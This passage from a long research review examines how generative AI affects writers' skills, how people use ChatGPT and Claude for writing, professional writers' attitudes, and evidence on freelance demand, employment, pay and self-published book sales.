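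The researchers also tested narrow skills. Lira's participants learned five principles and soon afterwards had to apply them to the same kind of letter. The Middlebury students returned to a topic they had studied. None of the experiments tested whether people could work out their own argument on a new subject, the ability that McCloskey and Fourie think writers lose when they delegate too early.

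### If writers will always have the tool

One could object that all these tests measure a situation that no longer arises. Few people worry that accountants have become slower at long division. If the grant writer will always have an AI, her unaided score matters little compared with how well she writes using it.

This objection is reasonable for routine writing by experienced people. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, how well people wrote without AI hardly predicted their grades with it, so an employer who wanted a passable press release would have lost little if the writer's own skill had declined.

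Liu and colleagues reply that some skills are prerequisites for others. A calculator can add fractions, but a student who never understands them will struggle with algebra. This argument is strongest for learners. A trainee who has AI write every application from the first day has no skill to lose, so comparing her with her own earlier work would show no decline. Only a comparison with trainees who learned without AI could show what she had missed.

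Writers also need skill to supervise the tool. The grant writer needs much the same judgement to notice that a fluent draft rests on a weak reason as she would to write a good draft. Researchers could test whether relying on AI affects this judgement without taking the AI away. One group of writers could rely on AI for several months while another worked mostly alone. Researchers could then give both groups the same AI draft, with a wrong figure and a claim the charity could not defend, and count how many writers caught them. Rismani and colleagues planted errors in an AI's suggestions, but they did not compare people with different histories of relying on AI.

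Kosmyna's recall test is also more useful here than as a measure of skill, because the grant writer has to know her own case. If the foundation calls to ask why the application stresses employment, reopening the document won't help her much if she never thought the argument through.

The objection is mainly about months of use, for which there is the least evidence. Most of these experiments gave people AI once, for less than an hour. The closest evidence on routine professional use comes from medicine, where one study found signs that endoscopists became less skilled after working regularly with AI. That study compared doctors' performance before and after AI was introduced, so other changes over the same period could explain the decline.

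## How people and professional writers use the tools

In an experiment, researchers choose the writing task and often decide how the AI may help. Chatbot companies can see what people ask for outside experiments, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of their users' conversations. The two companies classify conversations differently, so the same request can look like support for a writer in one study and replacement in the other.

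### What people ask ChatGPT to write

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, used software to classify a large sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts. In mid-2025, writing accounted for about a quarter of all messages and about 40 per cent of work-related messages, making it the most common use at work. In about two-thirds of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by editing or translating it. In the rest, they asked for new text.

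This suggests that most people bring something of their own to ChatGPT, but the category is broad. The supplied text could be a colleague's report or another chatbot's draft. Chatterji and colleagues also counted requests for arguments and summaries as changes to the user's text, though a user can make such a request by just naming a subject and asking for a short essay. Without those requests, the share falls to a little over half.

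Counting messages makes revision look more common relative to drafting. Suppose a grant writer asks ChatGPT for a complete application, then sends six more messages asking it to shorten or soften that draft. She has probably added one message to the "new text" group and six to the revision group, although ChatGPT wrote every word.

### Automation and augmentation in Claude conversations

Anthropic has published several editions of its Economic Index, a study of how people use its Claude models. Its software assigns each conversation to one of five types, which Anthropic (2026) classes as either automation or augmentation.

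| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little further discussion, such as translating a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and sends back corrections, such as asking for an edited email to sound more casual | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through the task with Claude over several exchanges | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on work | Augmentation |
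| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

The balance between augmentation and automation on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, has shifted back and forth. In its January 2026 edition, Anthropic classed 56 per cent of conversations from January 2025 as augmentation and 41 per cent as automation. By August 2025 automation was slightly ahead, but by November augmentation led again, by 52 per cent to 45, and its share rose slightly further in February 2026. Automation was more common among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, accounting for 77 per cent of their use in the September 2025 edition.

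None of these figures is for writing alone, and about a third of the Claude.ai conversations involved coding or similar work. The January edition has a little evidence about writing. In its descriptions of common requests, words such as "draft" were prominent where people used Claude directively, while "edit", "rewrite" and "revise" were prominent where they worked through a task with it. Anthropic's software wrote those descriptions, so they don't show how often users themselves used these words.

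The newest edition, from June 2026, sorts conversations by what Claude produced. Anthropic reports how much discussion went into some kinds of text but does not divide each kind between automation and augmentation. In the chat products, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, an agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision, the median session that produced one had one human prompt.

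Anthropic found that requests for blog posts were similar in Claude Code and in chat, so people seem to delegate more of the same job when the product is designed for it. Claude Code users often choose more capable models, but the difference in how much they delegate remained when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model. People who choose an agent may still differ from those who choose a chat window, for instance by having more blog posts to write.

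Another result supports OpenAI's finding that people give the tool existing text to work with. Anthropic estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt and each reply. Claude's replies required about one more year than the prompts on average, but the gap almost disappeared for blog posts, emails and academic papers. Anthropic suggests that people requesting these texts usually paste in a draft or source material written in a similar style. The measure can't distinguish drafts from source material, although a writer who pastes in a draft has contributed more than one who pastes in a source.

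OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories can lead to opposite conclusions about the same writer. If a grant writer finishes her application and asks an AI to correct the English, OpenAI's researchers would count this as changing her own text, while Anthropic would probably class it as directive use, and therefore as automation. If she instead asks the AI to write an application from a title and spends an hour refining the result with it, Anthropic could class the conversation as augmentation, although the AI supplied most of the argument.

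Anthropic's categories describe how people work with Claude, which is useful for comparing products or tracking habits over time. They are a weak measure of who contributed the ideas, because a writer who gives thorough instructions may need only one exchange, while a writer with no ideas may need thirteen.

### What a conversation log leaves out

A conversation log records what people asked for and received, but not what ideas or material they already had or what they did with the answer. The log of a grant writer's short request looks the same whether she spent a week visiting classes beforehand or started with nothing in mind. It also looks the same whether she then submits the AI's draft, takes one sentence from it, or writes the application herself.

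Session logs from writing experiments are more informative than chat logs because they include the document. In Jelson and colleagues' study, one student took ideas from ChatGPT but typed the essay alone. OpenAI, seeing only the chat, would have thought the student was asking for an essay.

To learn more about what happens outside the chat, Anthropic began a survey in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Of these, 68 per cent said they learned more with AI, and 57 per cent said it had made their skills more valuable. Those who used Claude in more automated ways reported learning at about the same rate as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode even while people report learning. That possibility is worth taking seriously because participants in Lira and colleagues' experiments misjudged how much they had learned from a single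 practice session.

The survey also found that 27 per cent of respondents had saved money on services they would otherwise have bought, which may have included copy-editing or translation. The survey's respondents are a poor sample of writers, though, because about 30 per cent worked in computing and mathematical jobs, only 12 per cent were women, and Anthropic excluded infrequent users.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work through tasks with it and less likely to hand tasks over. If people gradually let AI replace them, the longer-standing users should have delegated more. They may have learned to use Claude better, but Anthropic notes that early adopters may always have been different and that dissatisfied users may have left. Following the same people over time would help to separate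 these explanations.

In a survey, students can describe the parts of their work that happen outside the chat. *Co-Writing with AI* (Bodei, Brumby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 students at UK universities about five stages of academic writing: finding ideas, finding sources, planning, drafting and reviewing. Most of those who used AI did so at only a few stages. Some used it early, to explore a subject, and others late, to draft and polish. Others used it at both early and late stages, to make the work easier and keep it moving.

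Bodei and colleagues then interviewed 12 postgraduates on a programme that permits AI in an assistive role, partly because students elsewhere may hide their use of it. Students may also have hidden their use in the survey, which relied on self-reports. Its sample was small and informal, with 70 students recruited through Prolific and 37 through personal contacts. Even so, the survey suggests that asking whether a student "uses AI for essays" groups together habits with very different consequences. A student who uses it to understand the reading still has to build an argument, which a student who uses it to draft may not have to do.

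### Rivals and collaborators

The most detailed recent evidence on professional writers' attitudes comes from a New York University survey. The same team had interviewed 25 experienced writers in 2025 and found that some competed with AI by focusing on what it did badly, such as writing rooted in a particular community. NYU Tandon's *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes* (2026), the university's summary of the research, quotes a screenwriter who said letting AI do her work would make her "miserable inside".

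Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 professional writers to test this idea. They used Prolific to recruit people who worked full-time in writing-focused jobs, most often in marketing, publishing and technology. Because they deliberately recruited both people with positive views of AI and people with negative ones, the survey can compare the two groups but cannot show how common each is.

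Three questions measured collaboration, for example by asking whether the writer must work with AI to get good results. Six measured rivalry, with statements such as "I consider Generative AI to be a rival at work." A writer could score high on both. The outcomes were also self-ratings of how the writers had reshaped their tasks and working relationships since AI arrived, how much effort they now put into developing 21 skills, and how productive and satisfied they were.

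The table gives the association between each attitude and each outcome, after adjusting for the other attitude, age, sex and education. A figure of 0.48 means writers who scored one standard deviation higher on the attitude scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on the outcome.

| Outcome, as reported by the writer | Collaboration | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Reshaping tasks | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Reshaping working relationships | 0.23 | 0.30 |
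| Effort on all skills | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Effort on writing skills | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Productivity | 0.31 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Job satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.01 (not significant) |

Writers who saw AI as a collaborator tended to feel more productive and satisfied, and those who saw it as a rival tended to put more effort into their skills. But these attitudes, even combined with age, sex and education, explain only 11 per cent of the variation in productivity, 6.5 per cent in skill effort and 5 per cent in satisfaction.

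Varanasi and colleagues conclude that collaborating with AI leads to long-term skill deterioration, but their main results don't support a claim that strong. Writers who scored higher on collaboration reported about the same effort on their skills overall, and slightly more on cognitive skills. The researchers measured effort because people are poor judges of their own decline. That is sensible, but it means they didn't test whether any writer had become worse, which would take a follow-up test without AI assistance.

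The researchers also sorted the writers into four groups according to whether they scored high or low on rivalry and on collaboration. The 146 writers who scored high on both reported putting the most effort into their skills and reshaping their work the most, while the 108 who scored high only on collaboration were the most productive and satisfied. NYU Tandon's summary presents the combination as the best for the long term. But modelling the two attitudes jointly did not explain skill effort significantly better than treating them separately, so the advice to cultivate both has weak support.

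A survey taken at one moment can show associations but not causes. Collaborating with AI may make writers more productive, but productive writers may also have more energy to try new tools. Employers could be responsible for both. Among writers who scored high on both attitudes, 59 per cent worked where policy encouraged AI, and an organisation that introduces AI carefully may also be a good place to work. Writers who care a great deal about their craft may practise it more and resent AI more, without the resentment causing the practice.

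Some of these results could also come from how people answer questionnaires. Someone who tends to agree with statements will score high on rivalry, collaboration and effort, which is roughly the pattern in the group that scored high on both attitudes. Varanasi and colleagues checked whether a single factor could account for most of the answers and found that it could not. That check would catch an extreme tendency to agree but could miss a moderate one. Following the same writers for a few years and collecting samples of their unaided work would provide much stronger evidence.

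### Which steps writers will hand over

In the NYU survey, poets and authors were more often rivals who did not collaborate with AI, while technical writers, business writers and editors who optimise pages for search engines tended to be collaborators. Some of these groups were very small, but the pattern fits what Reza and colleagues found when they asked writers which parts of the process they wanted to control.

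Reza and colleagues picked the papers for their review from 1,676 search results in the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing research. They chose it because a trial search found relevant papers there far more often than in three other libraries, but this probably left out work by education and literature scholars.

In interviews, academics and others who write mainly for content wanted to keep control of planning, while fiction writers and others who care most about form wanted to keep control of translating ideas into text and reviewing it. An academic may therefore welcome an AI that turns notes into paragraphs, while a novelist may accept help with the plot but refuse help with the prose. An earlier study in the review found that story writers saw control over the wording as essential to their identity as writers.

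The division is rough. Another study in the review found that some writers regard the struggle for ideas, including writer's block, as part of being a writer. Content-focused writers may also be protecting less than they think, since many AI ideas entered the drafts based on people's own outlines in Gero and colleagues' experiment.

Interviews with 15 people can show why writers set different limits on using AI, but larger surveys are better for measuring how common those limits are. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025), a University of Cambridge report produced with the Institute for the Future of Work, surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain and 74 people who work in publishing. About a third of the novelists used AI, mainly for tasks such as looking up information. About 8 per cent used it to edit text they had written, and 97 per cent were extremely negative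 about AI writing whole novels.

The low figure for editing makes sense if novelists are protective of form. A novelist who asks for a smoother sentence gives up the part of the work that matters most to them, while an economist who does the same may feel that little has changed. Novelists with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer, so the true level of hostility may be lower.

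Ghostwriters have less reason to worry that a text won't sound like them, since they write in other people's names. *AI and the Writing Profession*, a 2025 survey by the agency Gotham Ghostwriters and the business author Josh Bernoff, covered many kinds of writers. Those who used AI reported greater productivity and higher income, and those who did not were pessimistic and fearful about the profession's future.

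That survey has the same cause-and-effect problem as the NYU one, because writers with plenty of well-paid work may be quicker to adopt new tools. The agency also makes its money supplying professional writers, so it is not a neutral sponsor, though it is hard to say which result would suit it. The agency invites writing professionals to take a second survey through a public link, and people who choose to spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire about AI are likely to have stronger opinions than those who don't.

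### When the amount of help is beside the point

Some writers object to AI assistance no matter how little of the text it produces. In 2022, Google gave 13 professional writers eight weeks to write a short story with access to Wordcraft, a text editor with a built-in language model. They could use the model as much or as little as they liked, and at least one used none of its text. According to Engadget's *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study* (2026), the project drew little public anger until August 2026, when another author posted a link to it on Bluesky.

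Other users circulated the participants' names, called them "The Shameful 13" and threatened to boycott their books. Much of the anger was about AI companies training models on copyrighted books without permission. The critics also accused the writers of making the technology respectable. Measuring how much each writer contributed would not address either complaint, and the lists made no exception for anyone who had used none of the model's text.

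The participants also understood the tool differently. Eugenia Triantafyllou, a Greek author of speculative fiction, said Google had presented it to her as a "story editor" and she had thought of it as similar to the random name generators fantasy writers already used. She said she had not known about the training data, had never used AI to write her stories, and would not take part in such a study today. Another participant, Allison Parrish, searched the web for the model's suggestions at the time to check for plagiarism.

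Authors now also face suspicion of using AI when they may not have. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, November 2026) describes a romance novelist whose agent dropped her after a British publisher ran her manuscript through the AI detector Pangram. The novelist had shown 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans to prove she wrote the book herself. Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, argues that such documents prove less than authors hope, because a writer can use AI throughout revision.

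Friedman's argument shows that the drafts cannot clear the novelist, but it is not evidence that she used AI. It also weakens the case for revision histories, which Amin and colleagues recommend as evidence of authorship. Eleven saved files show that a book changed, but not who changed it. A session log would be more convincing, but a novelist would have to start recording before anyone accused her.

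## Jobs, pay and the demand for writers

Writers can also lose work even when no one doubts their honesty, because a client who needs fewer hours of writing may hire fewer writers. But clients may also order more writing if it becomes cheaper, and the total amount of work for writers then depends on how much more they order.

### How cheaper writing changes hours of work

Economists describe the clients' response with the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose that writers' hourly pay stays the same and that the price of a text falls in line with the hours it takes. If a tool makes writers *g* times as productive, the price drops to 1/*g* of what it was, and clients with an elasticity of *e* buy *g* to the power of *e* times as much text. Each text takes 1/*g* of the hours it used to, so total hours change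 by the factor

*g*^(*e* − 1)

In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT cut writing time by 40 per cent. Each text then takes 0.6 times as long to write, so *g*, the factor by which output per hour rises, is 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

| Elasticity | Text that clients buy | Total hours of writing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 40% fewer |
| 0.5 | 29% more | 23% fewer |
| 1 | 67% more | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 115% more | 29% more |

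The same tool can therefore reduce the work available to some writers and increase it for others. An adult literacy charity has little use for twice as many grant applications, because only so many foundations fund that cause. An online shop with ten thousand products and no descriptions might order a lot of cheap copy. Noy and Zhang thought demand for programming could grow enormously if it became cheaper, but were less sure about advertising and communication.

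The formula leaves out clients who stop hiring writers and use AI themselves. If 30 per cent of demand disappeared this way, total hours would be 0.7 × 1.29, or about 0.9 of the old level, even with an elasticity of 1.5. The 29 per cent gain would become a loss of about 10 per cent.

The formula's other assumptions can fail too. An agency might keep the saving instead of lowering its prices, and then clients would have no reason to buy more and writers would lose the full 40 per cent of hours. Hourly pay may fall as more people become able to do the work, as in Agrawal and colleagues' model. The hours may also go to different people. Noy and Zhang ask whether companies will get the best advertising from one senior manager directing ChatGPT or from ten juniors editing its output, and the formula gives the same result for both.

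### Freelance writing before and after ChatGPT

On platforms such as Upwork and Freelancer.com, clients post short jobs and freelancers bid for them. The effects of a new tool should appear there early, because a client who no longer needs a writer stops posting jobs.

Job posts rise and fall for many reasons, so most researchers who study these platforms use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change in writing jobs after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the change over the same months in jobs that ChatGPT could hardly do, and attribute the difference to ChatGPT. This works only if both kinds of job would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT.

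In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu analysed about 1.7 million job posts on a large global platform from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for automation-prone jobs had fallen by 21 per cent relative to those for more manual jobs. In a summary for Imperial College London, Zhu reported a fall of 30 per cent for writing and 20 per cent for coding. The manual group included data entry, which AI may also have reduced. If so, the true fall in writing jobs was larger.

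Average pay for the automation-prone jobs rose very slightly. The researchers suspect that clients gave simple jobs to AI and kept hiring people for complex ones, which pay more. That shift can raise the average even if no writer gets a raise.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million freelance job posts into 116 groups by the skills required. GPT-4o labelled each group as replaceable by LLMs, complemented by them or unaffected, and the researchers overruled it where they disagreed. Posts in the replaceable groups, such as writing and translation, fell by 25 per cent relative to the unaffected ones. The number of these posts fell by only 7 per cent, and the rest of the gap came from growth in the unaffected groups. The 25 per cent figure is the better estimate of ChatGPT's effect, though a freelance writer would have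 noticed something closer to the 7 per cent drop.

Demand fell most for standard texts, by 59 per cent for "About Us" pages and 52 per cent for real estate writing, compared with 23 per cent for translation between Western European languages. The declines were concentrated in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less.

Researchers who follow freelancers instead of job posts have found smaller losses. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, used the work histories of about 80,000 people on Upwork up to April 2023. Freelancers who offered writing, editing or proofreading got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month than those in less affected occupations and earned 5.2 per cent less. The average freelancer earned around 200 dollars a month on Upwork, so the loss would be about 10 dollars a month.

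The 30 per cent fall in posts and the 2 per cent fall in jobs per freelancer measure different things, which may help explain the gap between them. Clients do not fill every job they post, and the least committed clients may have been the first to turn to ChatGPT. Hui and colleagues also included only freelancers who still had a profile in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had closed their account. Their data end five months after ChatGPT's release, when many clients had not yet tried it.

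They also found that a strong record did not protect freelancers, and saw signs that the best ones lost more than the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI took only simple work. It makes more sense if AI narrowed the gap between good and mediocre writers, as it did in Noy and Zhang's experiment, since clients would then have less reason to pay extra for a good one.

Translators seem to have done worse. According to *AI and Jobs* (2023), their earnings from translation on one platform fell by an average of 29.7 per cent relative to those of freelancers in construction design.

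The number of jobs in these markets fell faster than the number of freelancers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, used a platform's records of job posts and bids and found more people bidding for each remaining job in the fields most exposed to LLMs. Some freelancers used ChatGPT to move into programming, where the average job paid 345 dollars, compared with 239 for other jobs. Those who moved gained even though demand for programming was also falling, but most of them already had high ratings and earned more per bid.

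### Clients who use the AI themselves

A count of job posts shows that clients hired less, but it doesn't show what they did instead. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines what companies bought, using records from Ramp, an expense management firm where Stevens works. More than half of the companies that paid freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing in the same quarter of 2025. Across all the companies, the marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent.

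Stevens estimates that the companies most dependent on freelancers spent an extra 3 cents on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work. The 3 cents understates the cost of using AI because it excludes spending on AI products from Google and Microsoft and the wages of employees who now write the prompts and check the results. The estimate covers all freelance work, not only writing.

Some of these companies would have stopped using freelancers within three years anyway. The heaviest users were also spending unusually large amounts on freelancers in late 2021, so part of the decline could be a return to normal. Still, the figures fit a market in which many clients have stopped hiring, and the elasticity formula is not useful for those clients.

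### What a good cover letter is worth

Freelancers have to write to win work even when the work isn't writing. A cover letter that responded closely to a job post used to suggest that the applicant had read the post and cared enough to spend time replying. Economists call this a signal, and it is informative only while it is hard to fake.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studies cover letters on Freelancer.com, which in April 2023 gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a letter for any job post. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The data cover more than 5 million letters for over 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, sent in the months before and after the launch. The researchers measured how well a letter fitted a job by the cosine similarity between the words of the two texts, giving rare words more weight.

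Of the members with access, 64.6 per cent tried the tool, and it wrote 16.8 per cent of all letters after the launch. Applicants sent more than three-quarters of these letters within a minute of pressing the button. The letters fitted the job posts better by 1.31 standard deviations, and people who had previously written the most generic letters gained most.

Workers with access also seemed more likely to get a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, with an estimated increase of 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.4 per cent. This increase disappears if workers with and without access were on even slightly different trends before the launch.

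The letters quickly became less useful as a signal to employers. Before the launch, a well-tailored letter made a callback more likely. Afterwards, that relationship weakened by 52 per cent, and the link between well-tailored letters and job offers disappeared. Letters written without the tool also lost value, though less than those written with it. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, but applicants who had put effort into a letter now got less credit for it, because employers could not tell which letters had taken effort.

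Employers relied more on work history instead. The relationship between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22 per cent stronger. The researchers found no change in how many jobs were filled or in what they paid, so employers seem to have adapted. Newcomers with no work history probably lose out, although the study covers only the first few months and one platform, where reviews of past work are easy to find.

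Cui and colleagues also found that applicants were more likely to win a job when they spent longer editing the AI's letter. Three more minutes of editing were associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of success, against an average of 0.44 per cent. People may take more care over jobs that suit them, so the editing may not be the cause. The result is still more hopeful than Noy and Zhang's finding that editing time made no difference to grades.

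A foundation that receives many polished grant applications faces the same problem as these employers. If a well-argued application no longer shows that a charity has thought hard about its work, the foundation may look at the charity's record instead, and a new charity has none. Noy and Zhang suggested that this loss of information could reduce the demand for writing. Customers may have valued a company's message partly because someone put effort into it, and the company has less reason to pay for that effort once customers can't detect it.

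### Writers on a payroll

Employers change their staff more slowly than clients change freelancers, and there is less evidence on employed writers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Writers* page listed 50,100 technical writing jobs in 2023 and projected 4 per cent growth over the following decade. The bureau has since listed 46,400 jobs in 2025 and cut its ten-year projection to 1 per cent, or 400 jobs. Median pay fell from 91,670 dollars in 2024 to 90,390 in 2025. Slator, which covers the language industry, reported that the bureau's outlook for translators and interpreters had also worsened in 2025.

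Vacancies show changes sooner, although the sources disagree. In *What impact is AI having on the job market?*, a count by the job-data company Bloomberry, vacancies for writers fell by 28 per cent in 2025, compared with 8 per cent for all vacancies. The writers category includes copywriters, copy editors and technical writers. Vacancies for journalists fell by 22 per cent.

The authors of *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* reach a calmer conclusion about newspapers.

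A 2025 study found that newspapers' vacancies for writers, editors and similar staff declined more gradually than their other vacancies, and that the editorial share of all vacancies did not fall. A newspaper that cuts every department can advertise fewer reporting jobs without changing their share of its vacancies. Newspapers also sell their writing, whereas most companies that employ copywriters pay for writing to help sell something else.

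The most detailed payroll evidence covers all occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, revised August 2026) used records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since 2025, mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more.

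The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do the task for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly complements the worker. This matches the theory in Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap*, but sorting occupations this way has the same problem as the automation and augmentation categories in Anthropic's Economic Index, which are a weak guide to who supplied the ideas.

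Payroll records also miss most authors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that 65 per cent of writers and authors are self-employed, and a novelist whose royalties halve does not appear in any count of lost jobs.

### More books, and less money for each

AI exposes self-published novelists to more competition from other books. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that monthly releases of new e-books on Amazon roughly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* puts the monthly total at about 300,000 by the end of that period. Detection software found AI text in almost no books from 2022 but in more than half of those released in 2025.

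Most of the AI books attracted few readers. Authors who were publishing before LLMs arrived have released more books since then, and their output of books written without AI has held steady. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore see no sign that AI has pushed established authors out.

Authors can keep publishing and still earn less. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, matched 14,419 self-published genre novels to daily sales records and ran AI-detection software on the full text of each. Novels with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20 per cent of the titles and earned 11 per cent of the revenue around their launch. These novels' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026.

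In the paper's sample, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. The sample begins with books published in January 2023, so the first quarter contains only new releases. If authors had published the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue in the sample would still have grown 13-fold by early 2026. Older books also tend to sell less, which lowers the average revenue per title as the catalogue ages.

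A fairer comparison counts each book's revenue from pre-orders through 90 days after release. On this measure, books released in 2025 earned less on average than those released in 2023 in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, earnings fell in seven of eight, so low-earning AI books cannot have caused the decline simply by lowering the average. In fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived last and was least common, books without AI text released in 2025 earned 35 per cent more than those released in 2023.

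This is fairly good evidence that AI books reduce human authors' earnings, although it is observational. Revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell, which steady growth in the number of AI books does not easily explain. Readers have limited time, so a surge of new human authors would have had a similar effect.

Some people who write with AI have done well. The most successful pen name in the data brought in $1.7 million from eight titles, before Amazon's commission. Of 385 authors who kept releasing books with substantial AI text, 287 published more books a month than they had before.

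### Interest rates, advertising and other causes

Clients and employers had other reasons to spend less on writing in these years. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and companies under pressure often cut their marketing budgets, which pay for much of copywriters' work.

Comparing writing jobs with other jobs removes the effect of a slump only if the slump hits both equally. Real estate writing, for example, had one of the steepest falls in Teutloff and colleagues' data, but US house sales also dropped sharply as mortgage rates rose, and agents with fewer houses to sell need fewer descriptions of them. Higher interest rates less easily explain why demand for "About Us" pages fell by 59 per cent while demand for chatbots nearly tripled.

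Cuts to advertising budgets are harder to rule out as a cause. Bloomberry found that vacancies for photographers and writers both fell by 28 per cent in 2025. Image generators may have replaced some photographers, but a general cut in marketing would produce the same pattern. However, Demirci and colleagues' comparison group included people who produce social media posts, whose work also depends on marketing budgets. A cut in those budgets should have reduced both kinds of work, yet writing fell much further.

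Economists have tested whether interest rates explain the fall in employment among young workers in general. *You're (not) Hired*, a study published by the US Census Bureau, attributes as much as a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment up to mid-2025 to monetary policy. It found no evidence that interest rates explain the rapid fall in hiring at the firms most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap they measured remains when they account for interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI, so they present their results as early signs, not proof of cause.

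Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026) found that employment in US information industries that rely on copyright fell relative to other industries after late 2022. The timing is a further reason to suspect that AI has reduced employment in the wider creative industries. But the industries studied employ many people who do not write, so the finding is only indirect evidence about writers.

### What writers say they have lost

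Writers' own accounts are more dramatic than the statistics. The journalist Brian Merchant collected stories from 12 professional copywriters, and Willison (2025) summarised them in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* as accounts of careers devastated by AI. One copywriter described going from feeling valued to being "relegated to someone who edits AI", which is close to the leftover role that Licklider warned about in 1960. Merchant collected the stories for a series called *AI Killed My Job*, so they illustrate the experience of losing work to AI but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

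*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, most of whom worked outside writing, in fields such as design. Twenty-one used AI in their work, and 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers. Thirteen were in both groups, and they had to use a tool that they expected to reduce demand for their work. One graphic designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and now takes AI 15 minutes at most.

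All of this evidence is self-reported, and freelancers seldom learn why a client stops sending work. Some will blame AI for work they lost to budget cuts, and others will make the opposite mistake. Reports of gains, such as the higher incomes of AI users in the Gotham Ghostwriters survey, are no easier to interpret.

### Where new work might come from

The case for growth in demand for writers is stronger than the freelance studies suggest, partly because of their design. Difference-in-differences cancels out growth shared equally by the groups it compares, so it would miss an increase in spending on every kind of freelancer by companies that AI had made richer. Most of these studies also stop in 2023, before clients had much time to find new uses for cheap writing. A retailer that sends every customer the same newsletter might in time want a different one for each region, with someone to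 plan and check them.

Some new demand appeared almost at once. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, posts for work on AI-powered chatbots rose by 179 per cent and those for machine learning by 24 per cent. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) ranks occupations by the share of their jobs that involve generative AI, with technical writers (6.1 per cent) and writers and authors (5.8 per cent) behind only computer programmers (8.5 per cent). Some of those jobs may be new, such as writing the instructions and test conversations for a company's chatbot, while others are probably existing jobs with a new requirement.

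More people are also publishing, and readers have benefited. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised the value readers got from new e-books by about 7 per cent in 2025, a small gain given that releases tripled. Some of that gain comes from books by people who would not otherwise have finished writing one.

Stevens also points out that total demand for workers can rise even as companies replace freelancers with AI, if those companies hire more people to run it. The payroll data are consistent with this for experienced staff in occupations where AI complements the worker.

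But the new work often goes to different people. Posts for novices fell even in the skills that Teutloff and colleagues classed as complementary to AI, and the freelancers who moved into programming were mostly the stronger ones. Many writers have also learned the trade through short, simple jobs. If clients now give those jobs to AI, trainees could find few openings even if total hours grow for a while.
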